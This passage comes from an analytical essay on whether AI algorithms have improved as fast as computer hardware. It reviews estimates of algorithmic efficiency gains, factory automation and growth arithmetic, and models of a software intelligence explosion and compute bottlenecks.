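The objection is a problem for some models. A model by the economist Joseph Zeira, which Aghion and colleagues discuss, implies that output per person grows at the rate of technological progress divided by the share of tasks that people still do. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when people do two-thirds of the tasks and 2% when they do half. By this model, growth should have risen as automation spread, but in the United States it was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. One possible explanation is that people invented new tasks as quickly as they automated old ones. Another is that the tasks they hadn't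 automated limited the gains from automating the others.

Even a large change in manufacturing can have a small effect on growth. Suppose that a fifth of all workers are in factories, that machines take over 90% of their work in 50 years, and that the economy needs factory goods and everything else in fixed proportions. Output that used to take 100 workers then takes 82, with two in factories and 80 elsewhere. If the 18 displaced workers find jobs making more of both, output rises by 22% (100/82), or about 0.4% a year. The effect is small because most people didn't work in factories, even though those who still do are ten times as productive.

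Automation on this scale also still requires human workers. A factory that needs a tenth as many workers as before still needs twice as many when it doubles in size, and so do its builders and suppliers. The machines and their workforce can grow together only when machines do the remaining work. Past experience therefore doesn't rule out rapid growth under full automation, but it suggests that an economy could be highly automated for decades and still grow at an ordinary pace.

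People disagree about whether automating the last factory jobs requires human-level AI. Some think that specialised systems could together run and expand factories long before AI can do everything people do. Others reply that planning a new factory, or working out why an unfamiliar machine has failed, takes broad knowledge and judgement, so an AI able to do all of this work would already be close to human level.

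## Have algorithms improved as fast as hardware?

How soon AI can do the work that people still do in factories depends partly on how quickly chips and algorithms improve. The argument's second premise is that algorithms have improved about as fast as hardware. This began as a rough finding about older computing problems, such as chess and production planning. By most estimates, AI algorithms have improved several times faster than the price-performance of chips. They have improved about as fast as training compute, the total computation used to train a model.

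### Splitting a speed-up in two

Researchers can measure the gain from algorithms by running an old program and a new one on the same computer, and the gain from hardware by running the same program on an old computer and a new one.

The production-planning problem that Hanson quoted comes from the mathematician Martin Grötschel and covers 1988 to 2003. Its 43-million-fold speed-up breaks down like this:

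| | Gain over 15 years | Number of doublings | Doubling time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1,000 times | 10.0 | 1.5 years | 1.6 times |
| Algorithms | 43,000 times | 15.4 | 1.0 year | 2.0 times |
| Both | 43 million times | 25.4 | 0.6 years | 3.2 times |

Because the gains from algorithms and processors multiply, their doublings add up, and algorithms account for 61% of them. The 43-fold gap between the total gains depends on the length of the period. If both trends had continued at the same rates for another 15 years, the gap would have grown to about 1,850-fold (43 × 43). The ratio of the growth rates doesn't depend on the length of the period as long as both rates stay constant. By this measure, algorithms improved about 1.5 times as fast as processors (15.4 doublings against 10.0).

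### Grace's six domains

Hanson took his evidence from a draft of Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Grace was a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. She collected records of progress in six areas and concluded that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to it as hardware had. If hardware doubled performance every two years, algorithms would have doubled it every two to four.

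| Domain | Progress | Role of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (SAT), or finding true-or-false values that meet a set of logical conditions | Programs in contests from 2007 to 2011 improved by 5% to 15% a year | Contests fixed the hardware |
| Chess and Go | Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year, and Go programs about one rank | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by about 5.5 digits a year | Unclear, because computing time also rose about 10,000-fold |
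| Physics simulations | Exponential gains in effective speed | About half |
| Planning and scheduling | Some programs doubled in speed every year | Tests used modern hardware throughout |
| Machine learning | Gains in percentage accuracy got smaller and smaller | Not separated from hardware |

Grace's range of 50% to 100% summarises very mixed results. The SAT programs got only 5% to 15% faster each year, doubling their speed every 5 to 14 years, which is well below that range, while the best planning programs exceeded it. The evidence that algorithms improved about as fast as hardware comes mainly from chess, Go and physics. The research group AI Impacts repeated the finding in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), but only "with low confidence" and without having recently examined the subject.

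Chess gives a fairly clean comparison, because rating lists test many programs on equal hardware. Grace found that the best program in 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best in 2006. Chess programmers' rule of thumb is that doubling a processor's speed adds 60 points, so better software was worth 4.3 doublings in seven years, or one about every 20 months. But the rule is rough, and almost all of the improvement came in a single jump in 2008, so projecting the average forward would be risky.

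One of the physics examples falls outside Hanson's factor of two. From 1970 to 1995, faster computers sped up simulations of magnetic materials by a factor of 1,000, and better algorithms sped them up by a factor of 10 million. Hardware gains doubled the speed every 2.5 years and algorithmic gains every 1.1 years, so algorithms improved 2.3 times as fast.

In linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when quantities can take any value, algorithms became 3,300 times faster while hardware became 1,600 times faster, a difference of only 10% in growth rate. But the algorithms hardly improved for seven years after 2004, so similar average growth over a long period doesn't mean that progress was steady.

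### Other algorithms since 2013

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several later studies that used better tests. In one, Koch and colleagues compared planning software from around 2001 with software from 2020. The new software was 9 times as fast on linear programs and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs, in which some quantities have to be whole numbers. Computers became 20 times as fast over the same period.

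Over 19 years, those gains give doubling times of 6.0 years for linear programs, 3.4 for mixed-integer programs and 4.4 for hardware. The doubling times for algorithms were again within a factor of two of hardware's. But both algorithms and hardware improved at most about a third as fast as in Grötschel's example, so we can't infer from their similar rates alone how quickly computing is improving.

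Average speed-ups can also miss important progress on problems that once took too long to solve. In one recent set of planning problems, 62% went from taking more than 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds within 20 years.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran SAT programs from 2019 on computers from about 1999. They solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s did on computers from 2019. Twenty years of better algorithms therefore helped about as much as 20 years of better hardware, which means algorithms improved much faster than in the contests Grace studied.

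Sherry and Thompson's much broader 2021 survey covers more than 100 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem. For inputs of a million items, only 30% to 43% of the families improved faster than hardware. Many barely improved, while others made enormous gains. The typical family therefore didn't keep up with hardware, even though the best-known examples did.

Better algorithms often give a larger speedup on larger inputs. A simple way of sorting a list of *n* items takes about *n*² steps, and a better one takes about *n* × log₂ *n*. The better method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million. The same algorithms would therefore show much less progress in a survey of small problems than in a survey of large ones.

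### Estimates for AI

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in AI by how much less computation it takes to train a new model to the same performance as an old one. Effective compute is the actual computation multiplied by this efficiency gain. If a developer uses ten times as much computation as before, and its new algorithms need a third as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has risen 30-fold.

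In an early estimate for image classification, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 well-known models and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to a hundred vision systems and got a doubling time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. In their results, which Epoch AI summarises, algorithms and computation each explain about 45% of the progress, and larger datasets explain the other 10%.

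Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied a similar method to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. A language model predicts text, and its errors fall in a regular way as developers make it larger and train it on more data. This allowed them to estimate how much better each year's models were than their size and data would predict. If *T*_N is the time in which better algorithms double the effective size of a model, and *T*_D is the time in which they double its effective data, then the doubling time of effective compute, *T*_C, follows from

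1/*T*_C = 1/*T*_N + 1/*T*_D

If *T*_N and *T*_D were both 16.8 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8.4 months. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is also 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. They found that growth in computation had contributed more to progress than algorithms had.

This method assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given time, which isn't true. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could have inflated the estimated rate by a factor of up to nine. If the error was that large, algorithms improved more slowly than chips. But when Whitfill and two colleagues made their own estimate in 2025, they also got about a threefold gain each year.

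More recent estimates tend to be higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the problem that AI tests soon become too easy to tell new models apart. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, *C*, and assumed that

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is the computation used in training, *k* is how much capability rises with computation, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less computation.

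The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a family differ in size but share a training method, so differences in their capability should come mostly from computation. The average value of *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

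Small errors in *k* have large effects because *k* is in the exponent. Used separately, the three families give annual savings of about 4, 5 and 20 times, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 (no algorithmic improvement) to 50.

In December 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team put the gain from algorithmic progress at about 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that it was between 2 and 200. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter lists his estimate with several others and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance of between 2 and 50. The published estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from 3 to 60 times a year.

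For a given level of capability, Scher drew a line through the amounts of computation that successive models needed to reach it. With few models to compare, this method can produce absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. A line through those two models would imply a fivefold saving every month, or about 244 million-fold a year.

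Estimates can also agree while measuring different things. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, three well-known figures imply that efficiency doubles every 6 to 8 months, but two measure the cost of training a model and the third measures the cost of running one. The essay attributes the third mostly to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by contrast, treats the agreement between the training and running estimates as a reason to combine them. If the gains have different causes, though, the agreement is a coincidence and doesn't make either estimate more reliable.

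### Compared with which hardware?

Hardware also has more than one rate of progress. Computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). That is a doubling every 1.7 years, close to the two years usually associated with Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips.

Training compute has grown much faster. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it has risen about fivefold a year for the models that use the most, which means it has doubled about every five months. If a dollar bought 1.5 times as much computation each year as the year before, better price-performance explains only about a quarter of those doublings. The remaining factor of 3.3 a year must have come mainly from spending more on chips and running them for longer.

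The table compares the estimates for AI with both kinds of hardware growth, assuming that price-performance doubles every two years. A figure of 1 means algorithms improved at the same rate as hardware. The entry for Gundlach and colleagues is a lower estimate from a study of how much different algorithms contributed.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Doubling time | Rate compared with price-performance | Rate compared with training compute |
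|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (images) | 1.7 times | 16 months | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (images) | 2.5 times | 9 months | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (language) | 2.7 times | 8.4 months | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (language) | 2.1 times | 11 months | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (many tests) | 6 times | 4.6 months | 5.2 | 1.1 |
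| Epoch AI newsletter (best guess) | 10 times | 3.6 months | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| Scher (best guess) | 20 times | 2.8 months | 8.6 | 1.9 |

All the central estimates have algorithms improving faster than the price-performance of chips, the measure closest to what Hanson meant by hardware becoming a million times cheaper in four decades. Even a gain of 2 times a year, the bottom of the newsletter's range, would be twice the rate for chips. By Hanson's measure, therefore, algorithms and hardware no longer improve at the same rate in AI.

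In the four most recent estimates, algorithms improve between about half as fast and nearly twice as fast as training compute grows. The two rates are also close on the capability scale. With *k* at 0.168, a fivefold yearly rise in training compute adds 0.168 × ln(5) = 0.27 to capability each year, while better algorithms add about 0.30. But this match partly reflects how quickly developers have chosen to increase spending. With constant budgets, training compute would have grown only about as fast as price-performance.

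*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) makes algorithms look less important. Computation at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, or about 12 doublings, while the algorithmic gains that all developers shared grew by a factor of 7.5, or about three doublings. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability, so much of the progress may come from methods that companies keep to themselves.

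### Examples chosen for their speed

People are more likely to write about algorithms that have improved a lot. Grace thought Grötschel had very likely chosen his planning problem for its large speed-up, and her physics data came from a report in support of funding large simulations.

The SAT results show how much the choice of problems can matter. The computer scientist João Marques-Silva chose a collection of problems to illustrate progress, and the time taken to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a factor of more than 16,000. It isn't clear whether he used the same hardware for both times. In the contests, programs improved by 5% to 15% a year. Contests are better evidence because the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows how the programs will do.

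Even the contests gave uneven results. Types of randomly generated problem that initially took more than 100 seconds took, on average, 12% as long two years later. Those that initially took less than a second took 57% longer on average. The measured rate of progress within a contest therefore depends on the difficulty of the problems chosen.

AI developers also know which tests people use to judge their models and can train for them, so a model may improve more on the tests than in ordinary use. The Epoch AI post suggests that this should lower estimates only slightly, because models that do better on tests also seem to improve at other things, but it acknowledges that this is a guess.

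### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation whether a model is large or small. Ho and colleagues say they made this assumption in 2025 because they didn't have enough data to test it. Experiments suggest that the assumption is wrong for some of the most important advances.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without a range of improvements. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computation, and all of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements must overlap.

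They then compared two designs for language models. The older one, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time, while the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017, can process many pieces at once. At a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, but at a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Extending that trend to the training runs of 2023 gives:

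| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else in the study | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes help more on larger training runs, and together account for 88% of the doublings. The total gain is well below the 22,000-fold figure that Gundlach and colleagues take from the 2024 study of language models, although better data and improvements they didn't test might explain some of the gap.

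Algorithms improved much less at small scales. For training runs of about 10^16 arithmetic operations, the total gain may have been only 20-fold, compared with 32-fold from ten years of Moore's law. Hanson's claim that algorithms improve about as fast as hardware therefore nearly holds for small models, but it fails for the largest ones.

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. Suppose developers train the same improved transformer with more computation every year. It is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, but its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. An estimate that uses the LSTM as its baseline would therefore show rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody invented anything new.

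*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) describes a similar pattern in a smaller set of experiments. Josephson and his colleagues tested improvements on a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, that was about a tenth of the full model's size. Three improvements that work at any scale together gave a 3.5-fold gain. Previous research had found gains of 10 to 50 times or more from advances that need large amounts of computation, above all the transformer.

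The large-scale figures in Gundlach and colleagues' study are uncertain because they are extrapolated from very small experiments. According to the Epoch AI post, the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the figures are right only if the trend holds over a further increase in computation of about 100,000-fold. The post also points out that models improved in the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains come from scale.

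### Better data

Most studies count any improvement that computation can't explain as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate technological progress from the growth that capital and labour can't explain. In AI, this unexplained improvement comes from better training data as well as better algorithms.

The Epoch AI post gives a reason to think that data matters a lot. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Their designs differ, but those differences alone seem unlikely to produce such a large gain.

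Over the same years, developers went from training on large amounts of unsorted web text to selecting text carefully and generating some of it with other models. Distillation can have an especially large effect. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it was distilled from, with about 3% of the training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model, so it overstates the saving.

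In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from data. He describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of larger models and more data. He adds that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, through new designs, better training procedures and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers.

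In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in language models between 2019 and 2025 with improvements in the text used to train them. The early dataset had about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The later ones drew on the whole web and used classifiers to select the most useful text. Data accounted for most of the progress up to 2024 under what Patel and Han call a "naive interpretation" of their results.

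Some evidence suggests a smaller role for data. In the research that Gundlach and colleagues reviewed, most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, although one newer dataset gave a tenfold gain. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate and still found a sixfold gain each year. Data probably explains a large part of the progress, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

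### Matching old performance or new

The result also depends on the level of performance researchers choose. An old model can reach a low level with a little more computation, so the new algorithms seem to save little. If only the newest models can reach the chosen level, an old model might need an enormous amount of computation, or never reach it. In image classification, this choice can change the estimated rate of progress about tenfold, according to Epoch AI.

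Chess programs have the same problem because extra computing power helps them less as they get stronger. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated in 1991 that a chess program has to run about six times as fast to search one more move ahead. In experiments from the 1970s that Grace describes, each extra move added around 200 rating points to a program rated between 1,400 and 2,000, but fewer to a stronger one.

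Suppose a new program is 200 points better than an old one on the same computer. The new program might match the old one when running on a computer a quarter as fast, which would be a fourfold gain from software. But the old program might need a computer 32 times as fast to match the new one, because each doubling of speed adds fewer points than the last. If the improvement took four years, software's doubling time would be two years by the first measure, the same as hardware's, and less than ten months by the second.

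## Why might the two rates match, and what would follow?

Hanson thought the match between the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress needed explaining because such different groups produce the two. Huge companies make chips through their own large, coordinated research programmes. He saw algorithms as coming from many small groups that copy one another and mostly work on their own specialised problems. The link between the two matters for AI because it affects how fast software could improve if computers stopped getting better.

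### Hanson's four explanations

Both technologies are digital, so engineers can reason about them formally, which might speed up progress in each. But many other digital technologies haven't improved nearly as fast. Another possibility is that chip designers and programmers both benefit from better software tools. Hanson doubted this because people in the two fields rarely give tools much of the credit.

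He also considered whether better algorithms make each new generation of chips possible, but that didn't fit what he had heard about chipmaking. He preferred the reverse explanation, that better hardware leads to better algorithms.

He suggested two ways this could happen. People may always have plenty of ideas for algorithms but lack the computing power to try them, so faster machines let them test more. Or they may already know better algorithms that are worth using only on big machines, because these algorithms need a lot of extra work to get started.

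An example shows how the need for big machines could produce a match. Suppose an old method takes *n*² steps to solve a problem with *n* parts, and a cleverer method takes 1,000 × *n*. For 100 parts, the old method takes 10,000 steps and the cleverer one takes 100,000, so nobody would use the cleverer one. For a million parts, the cleverer method is 1,000 times as fast.

Suppose people always work on the largest problem that the clever method can finish overnight. Each time computers double in speed, that problem doubles in size, and so does the clever method's advantage over the old one. Algorithms then seem to improve exactly as fast as hardware, even though nobody has invented anything new. They would seem to improve half as fast as hardware if the old method took *n*^1.5 steps, and twice as fast if it took *n*³.

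Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* adds a third source of better algorithms, theoretical insight that people can use straight away. Such insight wouldn't explain why the rates match, but both of Hanson's routes would, so Epoch AI tentatively favours hardware as the underlying cause.

### Evidence from language models

Some advances in AI clearly had to wait for larger machines. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of reducing the memory a language model needs. Researchers tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that had enough memory anyway, so it didn't look very useful. It became important once models were much larger. But layer normalization, which makes training more stable, already helped the small networks of 2016.

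Gundlach and colleagues could explain some of the doublings in efficiency by 2023, and they attribute 72% of those to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The transformer's advantage grows with training computation, which was rising about fourfold a year for notable models, so the advantage kept increasing long after the transformer was invented. They suggest that growing computation, more than a steady supply of new ideas, may explain most of the measured progress.

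In 2024, Ho and colleagues gave the transformer a much smaller role. They estimated that it cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7, with a confidence interval of 3 to 46, which would be only a fifth of the total gain. But they used a single average figure for the transformer. They also saw no clear slowdown after its release, but this is weak evidence against Gundlach and colleagues' view, because progress wouldn't have slowed if the transformer's advantage was growing with scale.

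### Have Hanson's predictions held?

When Hanson wrote, the speed of individual processors was growing more slowly than before, but computers were still gaining power by running more processors at once. He predicted that algorithms able to run on many processors in parallel would keep improving at the old rate, while those that must take one step after another would improve more slowly. When progress in parallel hardware eventually slowed too, progress in parallel algorithms should slow by a similar amount.

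The planning programs described earlier fit the idea that progress in hardware and algorithms slows down together. Both improved much more slowly in the later comparison, which ran to 2020, than in Grötschel's example, which ended in 2003. But Grötschel probably chose an unusually good example, and researchers may simply have used up the easy improvements.

AI also fits Hanson's prediction in one respect. As parallel chips improved, transformers replaced LSTMs, which suit those chips less well. But AI algorithms have improved several times faster than the price-performance of chips, a larger gap than the prediction allows.

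His explanation could still hold if researchers care about how much computing power they have rather than its price. Developers have spent far more on chips each year, and AI algorithms have improved about as fast as training compute has grown. His prediction about a slowdown in parallel hardware remains untested in AI, because the supply of computation is still growing quickly.

### A common cause, or chance

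Something else might drive both rates, such as how quickly researchers learn from one another or how fast firms adopt new technology. But these affect every technology, and very few have improved as fast as computers.

Money is a better candidate explanation, because a growing computer industry can pay for more chips and more researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that each year staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold. When the two inputs grow together, we can't tell from past trends which of them produced the better algorithms.

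A company could find out by giving some research teams more people and others more computing power, chosen at random. That would be expensive, so the paper suggests asking research managers instead how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The match could also be a coincidence. Many families of algorithms have barely improved, and people tend to write about the ones that have improved a lot. "Within a factor of two" is a loose standard. If hardware performance doubles every two years, algorithmic performance could double every one to four years and still count as a match. Over 40 years, that range covers gains from about a thousandfold to a trillionfold.

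### Could software improve quickly on fixed hardware?

If growth in computing power drives algorithmic progress, software progress should slow sharply when that growth stops, no matter how many researchers are working. If researchers' effort matters most, AI that could do their jobs might make software improve much faster than hardware. Better software would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, which would improve the software further. Researchers call this possible feedback loop a software intelligence explosion.

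In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine whether the loop would speed up or die out. They imagine AIs that run on a fixed set of chips and write research papers. At first the chips run one AI, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs.

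Suppose the next doubling takes three papers, because discoveries are getting harder. Two AIs can write those in a month and a half. If each doubling continues to take 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, progress speeds up and becomes infinite after eight months. If each instead takes three times as many, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

More generally, let *r* be the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling then takes

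2^(1/*r* - 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Eth and Davidson use several estimates of *r* from Epoch AI, including 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for SAT programs. The figure for image recognition could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for kinds of progress that these estimates miss, they guess that *r* is between 1 and 4 for AI.

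But all this evidence comes from years when researchers were getting more computing power. If that growth produced some of the gains, the estimates overstate the contribution of human effort. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If *r* is 2, software would improve without limit within three and a half months, so some physical limit would have to stop it first. If *r* is 0.5, software would be only 13 times as good after a year. Their range includes both values, so we can't tell from it whether an explosion would happen.

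Training time is another obstacle, because a new AI system can take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, for example, developers could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better system. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

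### Do researchers need more computing power?

Even if AI could provide unlimited researchers, they would still need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. It is zero if extra researchers are useless without more computing power, and above 1 if they can replace it fairly easily.

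The table shows what would happen in this type of model if the number of researchers rose 1,000-fold while computing power stayed the same, assuming the two start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in useful research |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.58 | About 330 times |

Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes a software explosion look possible.

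They then assumed instead that researchers need to run experiments nearly as large as the newest models. The computation for one such experiment has become more expensive because the models have grown so quickly. The elasticity is then about zero, which means that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. In that case, an explosion could happen only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could also cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

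They don't know which assumption is right, and they had only 27 observations. They also lacked data on research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computation for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant. If it changed a lot, both results could be wrong, and the one that assumes large experiments could be badly wrong.

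The two assumptions differ in how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the computation that experiments need. If researchers could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, each of them could run GPT-3-sized experiments. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much computation. More careful AI researchers could get more from each test by catching mistakes before running it and stopping it as soon as the result was clear.

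This would work well for advances that show up in small models. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, an advance like the transformer could look unimpressive in a small test, and researchers might abandon it. Tom Davidson has objected that algorithms kept improving even though few projects could afford the largest experiments. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which would have been a huge amount of computing power a few years ago.

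*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found less dependence on large experiments. It estimated how much computation researchers had used to develop a list of past innovations. Limiting each project to eight advanced chips, or to the computation used to train GPT-2, would still have allowed half of them. But this count treats all innovations equally, and a few have mattered far more than the rest. If the transformer and a handful of others produced most of the progress, a limit that allowed half the innovations could still have prevented most of the gains.

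*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives another reason not to assume that fixed hardware would stop progress. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because those were useful to developers building ever larger models. If computation stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount, though we don't know how many there are to find.

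### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The same paper estimates what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. It uses Epoch AI's index of capabilities, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The loop sustains itself if

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, *b* is how much research effort rises with each extra point of capability, and *c* is how many points developers gain from better algorithms. The central values are 1 for *a* and 6.5 for *c*, so *b* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

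Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is an overestimate according to the paper. Even if the figure were accurate, the gain followed an increase of about 16 points, so each point would have raised productivity by only about 9%. On these figures, the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that some earlier studies of a software explosion used overly conservative estimates.

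An experiment in the paper suggests one reason the loop might stay weak. AI agents tried to cut the time needed to train a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars in a run. People kept finding improvements as they spent more, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. If agents run out of useful ideas that quickly, running more of them won't help much. The result comes from one task and one run, though, and better agents might keep finding improvements for longer.

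Some models leave out this dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is about when AI could replace human research labour, and doesn't cover whether a shortage of computation for training or experiments would hold the AI back. It can therefore show that automated researchers might be numerous and capable enough for an explosion, but not that they would have enough computation.

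If the loop stays weak and computation grows more slowly, AI could take much longer to reach a given ability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's projections of its own computing power to estimate when AI will complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person a month. Its estimate is seven years later than the date implied by the past trend. The estimate assumes no software explosion happens first.

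### Closing a cost gap

Suppose AI could already do a factory worker's job, but the computing cost 1,000 times as much as the worker. Costs would have to halve about ten times before the machine was competitive, since 2^10 is 1,024. If hardware halves the cost every *H* years and algorithms halve it every *A* years, this takes

10 / (1/*H* + 1/*A*) years

The two rates add because an improvement in either makes the same work cheaper.

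| Hardware halves costs every | Algorithms halve costs every | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Never | 20 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 1 year | 6.7 years |
| 1 year | Never | 10 years |
| 4.4 years | 3.4 years | 19 years |

The last row uses the rates from the later comparison of planning programs.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* does a similar but more complicated calculation for the cost of training an AI. It combines hardware, algorithms and spending with an estimate of how much computation the training would need, and gives a probability for each year. The calculation for the factory worker leaves out spending because larger budgets can bring forward the training of a capable AI but don't make it cheaper to run afterwards.

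That calculation also assumes we know the size of the gap. Plausible estimates of the computation needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of 10,000, or about 13 halvings. If hardware and algorithms each halved costs every two years, that uncertainty alone would move the date by about 13 years. The price of robot bodies also might not fall as fast as the price of computing.

Most importantly, the calculation works only if the AI can already do the job but costs too much. If nobody knows how to make an AI that can find out why a chip plant has stopped working, making existing AI 1,000 times cheaper won't necessarily produce one. Cheaper computation might help researchers discover how, but we can't work out when they will by counting how many times the cost halves.

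Step 4 of the main argument depends on the combined rate of improvement, not on whether the two rates are equal. Planning programs and processors improved at similar rates, but would still take 19 years to close the gap. If hardware costs halved every year, the gap would close in ten years without any algorithmic progress.

The reason the two rates match affects what happens to the combined rate if one of them changes. Suppose hardware progress slows to halving costs every four years. If algorithms keep halving them every two years, the gap takes 13 years to close. If algorithms depend on hardware and slow down with it, the gap takes 20 years. But if research effort drives algorithmic progress, AI could shorten the wait. Eth and Davidson guess that automated researchers might initially double software efficiency every month or two. Suppose such researchers arrived after five years of equal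 progress, with half the halvings still to come. If algorithms then halved costs every two months, the rest of the gap would close in about nine months.

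## Do the premises show that the transition is near?

An automated economy that could double every year would grow just as fast whether it arrived in 2035 or 2135, so measurements of factories don't show which date is more likely. Binder calculates that American industry with free labour could have grown more than twice as fast in 1947 as it could today, but almost eighty years later the transition still hasn't happened.

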